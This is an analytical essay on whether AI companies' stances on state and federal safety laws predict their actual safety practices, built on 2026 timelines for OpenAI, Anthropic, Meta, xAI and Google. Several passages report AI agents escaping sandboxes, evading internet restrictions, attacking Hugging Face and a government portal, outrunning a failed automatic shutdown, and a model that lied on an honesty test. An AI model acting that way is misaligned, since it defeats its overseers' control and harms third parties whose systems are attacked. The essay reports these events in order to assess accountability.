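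xAI has the widest gap between words and practice. In 2026 Musk told a court that AI "could kill us all", but the institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

These examples are persuasive about particular companies, but the institute didn't count how many commitments companies kept and broke, or measure how well rhetoric predicted practice across all nine companies. Measuring this might weaken its conclusion, because some companies' words match their scores. Meta's leaders have historically said little about catastrophic risk, and its safety record is weak. Mistral's chief executive has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", and Mistral came last.

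Dismissing the risks may therefore predict poor practice better than warning about them predicts good practice. Kwon and colleagues found hints of a similar asymmetry in environmental lobbying but couldn't establish it. For AI, the evidence comes from very few companies, and the graders who assigned the safety grades also read the dismissive statements.

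## Following companies over time

Google in 2026 has much more in common with Google in 2024 than with Anthropic. If a company changes its position and then its safety practice, its size and founders are unlikely to be the reason, because they stayed the same.

The timelines below list policy positions in one column and safety practices in the other. Each position appears at the date the company took it, even if the company later describes it differently. Each practice appears at the date it began, which can be weeks before the company announces it. The order of the dates rules out some causes, since a position is unlikely to have produced a practice that began earlier. It can't rule out a third event that changed both, so the timelines also include incidents, lawsuits and new laws.

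### OpenAI's reversal

| Date | Policy position | Safety practice and outside events |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman suggests licenses for powerful models | |
| Aug. 2024 | Opposes SB 1047 | |
| Mar.–May 2025 | Asks for federal preemption; Altman calls required approval "disastrous" | Revises its safety framework (April) |
| Aug. 2025 | Asks Newsom for other ways to comply with state law | |
| Feb. 2026 | | Releases GPT-5.3-Codex; a watchdog alleges a breach of SB 53 |
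| May 2026 | Endorses SB 315 | Publishes a framework for legal compliance |
| July 2026 | | Its models attack Hugging Face |
| Aug. 2026 | Asks California to strengthen SB 53 | Announces a two-week pause in some training |
| Sept. 2026 | Endorses four more California bills | Pauses training of its most capable models |
| Oct. 2026 | | Resumes training; dismisses three safety researchers |
| Nov. 2026 | Proposes shared limits on AI development | California sues; OpenAI publishes new containment rules |

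Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI moved away from supporting strict regulation and also loosened its own rules. In April 2025 it revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to let it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The revision came between its request for preemption in March and Altman's "disastrous" remark in May. The three events are too close together to tell whether OpenAI's policy position or its safety practices changed first, and growing competition could explain all of them.

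The first public dispute over SB 53 also involved OpenAI. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by not following its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group argued that the framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

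OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article that presents the Midas Project's case, reports that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

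A timeline should record this as a disputed breach. But even by OpenAI's account, the company clarified an unclear rule in the report it published with the model, and the clarification favored release. Its reading would be more convincing if it had settled the rule's meaning months earlier.

OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 in May 2026, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain the start of the reversal. Existing legal duties are a better explanation. California's SB 53 already applied to OpenAI, and on 28 May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices matched SB 53 and the EU code. After that, OpenAI would have needed little extra work to comply with most of SB 315.

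The endorsement also served OpenAI's goal, held since 2025, of having one set of rules nationwide. OpenAI used to ask Congress to override the states, but it now uses the states to influence Congress. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes this strategy as "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar laws until they amount to a national standard that Congress can copy.

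The same post shows why analysts need to record when a company took each position. Lehane lists SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI "has supported". But the September 2025 register for SB 53 doesn't list OpenAI as a supporter, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against the bill that year. An analyst who relied on the 2026 post would wrongly credit OpenAI with endorsing SB 53 while the legislature was considering it.

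### From the attack to the request

The August request to strengthen SB 53 has the clearest order of events of any change in these timelines. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers in ways that let them execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of research to decide what could resume, and it paused some training for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, and on 21 August it asked California to require monitoring during development.

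So the incident came first, the practice second and the position third. That order fits a company endorsing what it already does, but it also fits one seeking an advantage, since OpenAI had just paid for safeguards that some rivals might lack. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the change could create a "moat" against smaller developers. That argument is weaker because Lehane's September post supported federal frontier rules that cover only the few laboratories with the most capable models. Such a law could still burden OpenAI's large rivals.

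Legal pressure was also growing before OpenAI made its request. On 4 August, a coalition of state attorneys general sent a letter criticizing OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to stop such tests until it could show that it could run them safely, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A company under such pressure has reason to propose a rule it finds acceptable before someone else writes a stricter one.

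OpenAI gives two reasons for its change of mind. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the company's own incidents as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards. Lehane writes that OpenAI reconsidered some bills because of a recent jump in capabilities. The timing is consistent with this second reason. On 1 September, eight days before Lehane's post, OpenAI announced that its new model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework, according to *Path to Astra*.

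OpenAI's request for a notification rule fits less well with the idea that it was endorsing its existing practice. It asked California to require developers to promptly notify any organization whose protected systems their models break into during development or evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's record on notification was mixed. One of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal in June, but the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If OpenAI knew much earlier, it was asking for a duty it had not been meeting. That would be better evidence of a real change than a request for monitoring it had already installed.

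### The pause, the new rules and the dismissals

On 20 September a research model at OpenAI got around a restriction on internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and stopped running them with tools. It decided to train a new version of the research model instead of continuing with the old one.

The pause is stronger evidence of care than any of OpenAI's endorsements, because the company lost research time whether or not a law passed. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". But the pause lasted only 11 days, and it began after a failure that would have looked worse if OpenAI had carried on. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Nine days before the pause, *OpenAI seizes on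 rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to a $200 plan to save capacity for existing ones.

The September incident also tested the safeguards OpenAI had announced in August. Staff were expected to stop a suspicious run unless they could identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. An analyst who had scored OpenAI on its August announcement would have overrated the company.

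OpenAI then changed its rules again. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Its aspiration is for these documents to become full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second employee looks for flaws in the argument and writes a report under OpenAI's guidelines, and each of the senior leaders who review it can veto the run. The veto is an internal check because all of them work for OpenAI.

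By November, OpenAI was training its models without live internet access. It required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A central system could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. The review before employee use addresses the Future of Life Institute's criticism in July, which advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use earlier. That advice came within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, so the dates don't show which led to the change.

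In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

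If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished staff for cooperating with outside scrutiny only weeks after asking legislators for more of it. The dismissals are little evidence about its safety practice if OpenAI's account is correct. An independent review of the messages could settle who is right. Either way, other employees may now be more reluctant to talk to evaluators, as the three researchers said they feared.

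California's lawsuit against OpenAI raises a similar question about disclosure. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November, accusing it of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). He also accuses it of obstructing the state's investigation by withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026).

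These are allegations, and a company that expects a lawsuit has legal reasons to hand over as little as possible. But they concern the disclosure of incidents, which OpenAI wanted California to require. If a court finds that OpenAI withheld information about incidents from investigators while asking for that law, its August request will have been a poor predictor of its conduct.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

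| Date | Policy position | Safety practice |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | Publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, with a pledge to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| July–Aug. 2024 | Offers to support an amended SB 1047, then writes that its benefits likely outweigh its costs | |
| Sept. 2025 | Endorses SB 53 | |
| Dec. 2025 | | Publishes a separate framework to comply with SB 53 |
| Feb. 2026 | Gives $20 million to Public First Action | Drops the pledge to pause on its own |
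| May 2026 | Endorses SB 315 | |
| July–Sept. 2026 | Gives another $20 million; Amodei calls for a slowdown | Discloses four break-ins by its models |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to put matching safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain dangerous capability. Version 3, released in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Five months earlier, Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 as a way to formalize practices it already followed. In the same month as the release, it made its first donation to a group that campaigns for stronger safeguards.

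Gallagher quotes two reasons given by Anthropic's staff. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result.

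Kaplan's reason leads to an argument for regulation. If only the most careful developer pauses, the others continue, and the public faces the same dangerous capability at the same time or slightly later. The careful developer also loses customers, researchers and influence over how the industry handles the risk. A law avoids this by stopping every developer at once. On this view, it is consistent for a company to campaign for strict laws while refusing to follow equally strict rules alone, just as someone can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money.

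The first objection is that Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the pledge. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is expensive, so a company that withdraws the promise as pausing becomes more expensive has given little assurance. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate commitments that reduced returns.

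A second objection is that conditions on pausing can leave every company waiting for the others. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under verifiable terms. Nobody has defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

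OpenAI's September pause shows that a company can stop alone for 11 days and stay near the frontier, but not that it could do so for a year. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI makes an argument like Kaplan's, saying that its pause hurt it competitively and that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground.

Gallagher separately criticizes how Anthropic responded to SB 53. To comply with the law, Anthropic wrote a thinner document instead of using its detailed policy. The thinner document defines levels of risk but, in Gallagher's account, attaches no binding safeguards to them. As a result, California can't penalize Anthropic for breaking the more demanding promises in the detailed policy. Legal caution could explain this, but a company that says a law merely formalizes its practices should have little trouble including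 those practices in the legal document.

Anthropic still showed some restraint after it dropped the pledge. In spring 2026, it limited access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws without human guidance, instead of releasing it to the public. The institute also credits the company for committing to third-party audits in its current framework. By Karnofsky's argument, testing could even become more honest, because admitting that a model is dangerous no longer commits the company to stop. If so, Anthropic should be acknowledging dangerous capabilities sooner in its reports since February than it did in earlier ones.

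The endorsement of SB 53 fits the explanation that companies endorse what they already do. The later events fit none of the four explanations neatly. Anthropic's support for law grew while its unilateral commitment shrank. This could be because it sees law as the right place for such commitments, or because it uses political support to make up for weaker promises. Anthropic has asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, so a useful test is whether it still supports a bill granting that power when one of its own models is close to the limit.

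OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta retreated from their pause pledges too, and some companies made theirs depend on what competitors do. These four companies took very different positions on SB 53, so knowing those positions would not have helped predict which of them would keep its pledge.

### Meta rises and xAI falls

The AI Safety Index appeared in December 2025 and again in July 2026, and 35 of its indicators were the same in both editions.

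| Company | Grade, Dec. 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 1st both times |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2nd both times |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 3rd both times |
| Meta | D | D+ | 6th to 4th |
| xAI | D | F | 4th to 7th |

Meta had the lowest total for policy positions at the end of 2025, but it was the only company whose grade rose. xAI's grade fell more than any of the other four, although Musk had asked for SB 1047 to pass.

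The changes in rank look larger than the changes in practice. In December, xAI scored 1.17, and Meta must have scored at least 1.0 to get a D. Meta therefore gained between 0.15 and 0.32 points to reach 1.32, while xAI lost 0.52. The survey also affects the comparison, because Meta answered it in 2026 and xAI didn't. The July edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so part of any company's change in score may come from the new indicators.

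New laws are the most likely reason for Meta's improvement. If its more detailed safety framework was a response to SB 53, then Meta's practice improved because of a law its associations fought. That would also help explain the opposition, since a company with weak practices has more work to do to comply with a new law.

Meta also offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks, which SB 53 doesn't require, so compliance doesn't explain everything the company did. The index may have had some influence. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, although he has an obvious interest in believing that.

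After Musk's post in August 2024, **xAI** published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and the full version that August, six months after its own deadline. In it, xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control may be greater with such models, because they often act on their own.

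Musk's post fits the definition of cheap talk well, since it committed xAI to nothing, and xAI later broke a series of promises or fulfilled them late. But the post was never xAI's formal position, so the company's later conduct is mainly evidence against using a founder's statement to predict what a company will do.

The rank correlation between the five companies' total position scores at the end of 2025 and the change in their grades over the next seven months is −0.56. Companies with friendlier positions tended to have less favorable grade changes, though chance would produce a result at least this negative about 18% of the time. Leaving out xAI gives −0.63. Counting OpenAI's fall from C+ to C as no change, since it may represent only a few hundredths of a point, gives −0.67.

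Companies' policy positions in 2025 would therefore have been a bad way to guess which companies would improve by mid-2026. The pattern doesn't mean that supporting regulation makes a company careless, because low-ranked companies have more room to improve and new laws require more of them.

### Google changes little

In 2024 Google opposed SB 1047 unless it was amended, and in March 2025 it asked for federal preemption of state AI laws. That month it also released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models. It published the card about three weeks later, and critics complained about the delay and how little safety information the card contained. Google said in its defense that the release was experimental, but the public could already use the model.

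A similar dispute followed in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect. Google released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had done further tests. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that people had been using Gemini 3.1 Pro during that week without a published evaluation, but Google's statements don't confirm this.

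The institute praises Google for adding coverage of manipulation, misaligned models and internal use to its written framework, but criticizes the company's "backsliding" on the framework's pause commitments. Google's overall grade stayed at C.

Google's policy positions and measured safety practices didn't change much, so its timeline provides little evidence about whether one affects the other. It does show that a company can oppose state laws for years, publish some safety information late and still test its models more thoroughly than most competitors.

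### Incidents and deadlines that affect everyone

| Company | Order of changes | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Incident, then practice, then the request to strengthen SB 53 | Endorsing what it already does, probably with a strategic motive |
| Anthropic | Practice, then endorsement of SB 53, then a weaker pledge | Endorsing what it already does, then treating law as a substitute for acting alone |
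| Meta | New laws, then better practice, with no clear change in position | Opposition from a company that had more to change |
| xAI | Musk's post, then broken promises | Cheap talk |
| Google | Little change in either | Business interests unrelated to safety testing |

None of these timelines shows that endorsing a law made a company more careful. In several cases, another event plausibly changed the company's practice, its position or both. For example, it would be a mistake to credit Anthropic's new framework to its endorsement, because Meta also published a framework as the same legal deadlines approached.

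One way to deal with shared events is to compare how companies responded to the same kind of event. The 2026 break-ins allow this comparison because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each had one. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 315 in May, published detailed accounts of their break-ins. Google and Meta, whose trade association had opposed the bill, confirmed theirs only after press reports.

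This is the best evidence in the timelines that a company's position can improve a forecast of its practices. The July index had given OpenAI and Google the same grade for information sharing, B-, so their positions on SB 315 would have predicted the difference between them when that grade alone would not. But four companies would split this way by chance one time in six. OpenAI also had less choice about disclosing than Google did, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI disclosed its role, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway.

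## Judging a new endorsement or objection

Timelines show what a company did after it took a position, but a legislator who receives a letter from a developer has to judge it before seeing what the company does next. An outsider can usually answer five questions about such a letter from public documents:

1. What would the law require that the company doesn't already do? The bill's subject is a poor guide. Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI backed in April 2026, dealt with AI catastrophes, but Munis reported that it would have limited developers' liability for them.
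2. Whom would it cost most? Even a careless company may support a law that costs its rivals more.
3. Was the outcome still open when the company took its position? Support that arrives after the final vote risks almost nothing.
4. What amendments did the company ask for? A request for a longer deadline keeps a duty in place, while a request for a lighter kind of review can remove most of it.
5. Do its trade associations and donations agree with the statement? Praise for a bill deserves less weight if the company also funds groups that fight it.

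### How much a statement should change the odds

The answers help an observer estimate what share of careful companies and what share of careless ones would take the same position. Suppose there are 100 companies of each kind, so a company picked at random has a 50% chance of being careful. If 80% of the careful companies and 40% of the careless ones would support a bill, it has 120 supporters, of whom 80 are careful. Learning that a company supports the bill raises the chance that it is careful from 50% to 67%. If 90% of the careful companies and 80% of the careless ones would support it, 90 of the 170 supporters are careful, and the chance rises only to 53%.

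| Type of law | Careful companies that support it | Careless companies that support it | Chance that a supporter is careful | Chance that a non-supporter is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately strict | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| Weak | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Very strict | 10% | 2% | 83% | 48% |

These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI companies. The table shows that support and refusal aren't equally informative. Almost every company supports the weak law, so refusing to support it is stronger evidence of poor safety practices than supporting it is of good ones. Almost no company supports the very strict law, so refusing to support it reveals little about a company's safety practices.

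Support rates depend on when companies take a position. If the governor has already promised to sign the moderately strict bill, careless companies have less to lose by praising it. If 75% of them support it instead of 40%, the chance that a supporter is careful falls from 67% to 52%.

The starting probability matters too. If a company's test results already indicate an 80% chance that it is careful, its support for the moderately strict bill raises that to 89%. For a company that starts at 20%, the same support raises the chance only to 33%, so a single endorsement shouldn't outweigh a poor record. An observer also shouldn't apply the same increase again when the company endorses a near copy of the law in another state, because a company that supported the first version would probably support the second whether or not it was careful.

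### When an objection is reasonable

A careful company can object to a bill because a duty is badly drafted, because the bill would expose sensitive information, or because another rule would reduce the risk at lower cost. Suppose 70% of careful companies and 85% of careless ones would object to a clause. If a company was thought 50% likely to be careful, its objection would lower that estimate only to about 45%.

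The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment that would require outside evaluations of frontier models, has some fixable problems of this kind. Developers would have to update a public risk report at least every 180 days, hire an evaluator within 30 days of each report, and have an evaluation at least every 120 days. A developer that updated its report only every 180 days would therefore need about four evaluations a year, not three. If the bill passed in early January 2027, evaluations might also have to start before the first risk report was due, even though evaluators must review that report.

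A company that wants the protection to work can propose one schedule for both duties and a later start date. An objection is more believable when the company names the clause it objects to, offers wording that keeps the protection, and drops the objection after legislators make the change. A general complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws is less informative, because a company can make it about any state law it dislikes.

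### Massachusetts and the four-month evaluations

In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed requirements for frontier developers as part of an economic development bill. The requirements go further than the Illinois compliance audit. Under the bill, evaluators would examine a developer's most capable models and assess each type of catastrophic risk themselves. They would also have to report publicly whether they disagreed with the developer's own account of the risks. The state couldn't use their findings to halt development, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

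Anthropic called the Massachusetts AI safety proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI and Google opposed it, while the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project sided with Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The companies took these positions while the outcome was open. The House version has no AI provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers still hadn't agreed in early December, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The session ends on 5 January.

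Anthropic's support is therefore better evidence of care than an endorsement of a bill that is sure to pass. A careless company should fear an evaluator who can tell the public that its risk report is wrong. But Anthropic has already committed to third-party audits, so it might find the law easier to comply with than its rivals would. The law would cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $3 million, according to *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网. That threshold would include Anthropic's largest competitors and exempt most startups.

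If negotiators drop the provision, Anthropic could still hire evaluators every four months and let them publish their disagreements. Doing so would be strong evidence that it wanted the scrutiny for its own sake, because a company that mainly wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to continue alone.

OpenAI argues that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the same risks. Donnie Fowler, who leads its state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. The comparison is fair about how deep the evaluations would go, but the amendment sets them on a schedule and doesn't require a release to wait for one. The evaluations could still delay a model by occupying the staff who prepare it.

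Lehane (2026) had already made this objection nine days before the Senate passed its bill, arguing in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states shouldn't conduct "highly technical reviews" that federal experts could do better. But in Massachusetts, private evaluators would conduct the reviews, not state officials. In letters on 18 and 19 August, OpenAI asked legislators to copy Illinois instead, which would remove the most demanding duty rather than fix it.

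OpenAI also described its position in a favorable light. In a 9 September post, Lehane listed "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation among the measures OpenAI had supported. This can be literally true, because the proposal includes a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois. But a reader who saw only that post could conclude that OpenAI backed the evaluations it had asked legislators to drop. The best test of OpenAI's stated preference for federal assessments is whether it supports a federal bill with evaluations as independent and frequent as those in Massachusetts.

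Google objects that no testing standards exist yet, which makes results and compliance uncertain, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). The amendment partly supports this objection, because it gives the attorney general a year to plan an independent evaluation system, including standards for who may evaluate, but evaluations could begin before that plan is ready. A company with this concern could ask for a later start and help write the standards. If Google still opposed the evaluations once good standards existed, its objection would look more like a way to avoid evaluation.

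### OpenAI's four California endorsements

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature. Only one, SB 1119, would place substantial new duties on companies that offer chatbots like ChatGPT.

| Bill | Who has new duties | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, on designating independent evaluators | A state agency and evaluators that seek the designation | Signed on 9 September |
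| AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors | AI auditors | Signed on 9 September |
| SB 1119, on children's use of companion chatbots | Chatbot companies | Awaiting the governor on 9 September |
| AB 1864, on screening orders for genetic material | Gene-synthesis companies and equipment makers | Signed on 30 September |

SB 813 had passed its last vote 37 to 0 on 30 August, and Governor Newsom signed it the day OpenAI endorsed it, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). CIO Dive reports that he signed AB 1405 the same day. Under the coding rule, OpenAI endorsed these two bills too late to raise its score. Newsom could still have vetoed the other two bills, as he did SB 1047, but OpenAI had taken no visible risk while legislators were deciding.

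The text of SB 813 also makes it easy for developers to support. It explicitly doesn't require any developer to hire an evaluator, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the scheme voluntary. The state has until January 2028 to decide how evaluators qualify. An earlier version would have given developers more protection in court. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law only treats an audit as relevant evidence in such a case.

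The duties in AB 1405 fall on auditors, who would have to enroll with the state and meet minimum standards, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, *AB 1405* (2025). AB 1864 requires gene-synthesis companies to verify their customers and check outgoing genetic material, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). These checks could make it harder to turn a chatbot's advice into a biological weapon, but AB 1864 doesn't require OpenAI to change its models.

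SB 1119 would require age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls. Lehane says it builds on protections ChatGPT already offers teenagers, so it could be another case of endorsing existing practice. The bill also concerns children's safety, not the catastrophic risks that the frontier laws address.

If 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones would endorse a set of bills like this, the endorsements raise a 50% chance that a company is careful only to 51%. The endorsements could still reflect a real change of mind, which is how Lehane explains them. An OpenAI executive who wanted mandatory evaluations might reasonably start with bills like SB 813 and AB 1405, because laws that create qualified evaluators could make those evaluations more practical later.

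A more self-interested explanation is that OpenAI, which was under legal pressure at the time, could gain goodwill by backing the bills while giving up little. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) describes the company's campaign in the states as a backup plan after the industry's push for a favorable federal law stalled.

OpenAI could show that it wants outside scrutiny by hiring an evaluator designated under SB 813, giving the evaluator access to unreleased models and letting it publish criticism, all without being legally required to. The law creates working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. If OpenAI used them to argue for easier qualification rules, its support for the bill would look more strategic.

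### Anthropic's leaked federal bill

Anthropic's most demanding public positions also need checking against what it asks for in private. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

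Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend the model. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That could have canceled the Massachusetts evaluations that Anthropic had praised three months earlier.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits, according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist at Transformer, argued that the draft made models much harder to block and set no standards or licenses for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks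 at the lowest price.

The criticism of self-certification is reasonable, but it also applies partly to the Massachusetts proposal, which some of the same advocates supported. Under that proposal, evaluators would certify their own independence, and developers could pay them if the state arranged no other funding. The attorney general would have to publish qualification standards and explore a license, but wouldn't have to create one. The advocates' different reactions probably have more to do with the power to block models and the loss of state laws.

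Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the draft made him "viscerally angry", though OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois approach had pleasantly surprised him in July. His reactions suggest that at least some advocates judge a proposal more by its content than by the reputation of the company behind it.

A careful company could have written the draft as a compromise that a divided Congress might pass. It could also want a court to review any order to block a model, so that an administration couldn't use safety as an excuse to punish a company it disliked. That concern would be understandable, since Anthropic had a public dispute with the Pentagon that year. But the draft also fits a company that wants credit for supporting strict rules while keeping the government from stopping its products. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic's public framework asked for an agency that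 could block a release posing "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". A requirement that the harm be imminent is much narrower, because a dangerous model might not cause harm until months after its release.

Anthropic told lawmakers that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A revision that protected stronger state laws would address only part of the criticism. Adding licenses for evaluators and lowering the threshold for blocking a model would be better evidence that Anthropic wants a law that could restrain it. Observers should compare the two texts before giving the company credit. Other companies may have circulated weaker drafts that nobody leaked.

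### The calls to slow development

In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow the development of frontier AI. Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the call. Their companies' safety scores ranged from 2.66 to 0.65, so support for a general slowdown doesn't distinguish careful companies from careless ones. The call also included no specific duty that would make a careless company hesitate to support it.

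Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) is more specific. It proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause. The plan is considerably stricter than the bill Anthropic was circulating a month earlier, which covered the release and use of models and set a high bar for blocking them.

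David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic might indeed be able to afford outside testing more easily than a smaller developer could. The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it would most slow the companies whose models already do much of their research. A company that expected to fall behind could still welcome the wait, since it would slow the leaders too.

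The next version of Anthropic's federal bill is an early test. If it leaves out the power to block training, legislators should give more weight to the bill than to the essay. Anthropic could also observe the waiting period with its own next major model. It might object, as it did when it dropped its pledge to pause, that acting alone would only help competitors. Even then, it could publish the date when a new model started helping with research, so that outsiders could measure how long it had waited.

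Meta rejects government review before release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned that delaying a model "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. He proposed that companies instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. This could be a sincere attempt to find dangers sooner, since a review just before release may come too late to change how the model was trained. But Meta would give up little by granting access without any power to delay a release. Meta could start sharing models now without a new law, but we would learn more from whether it delayed a release after government testers found a serious problem.

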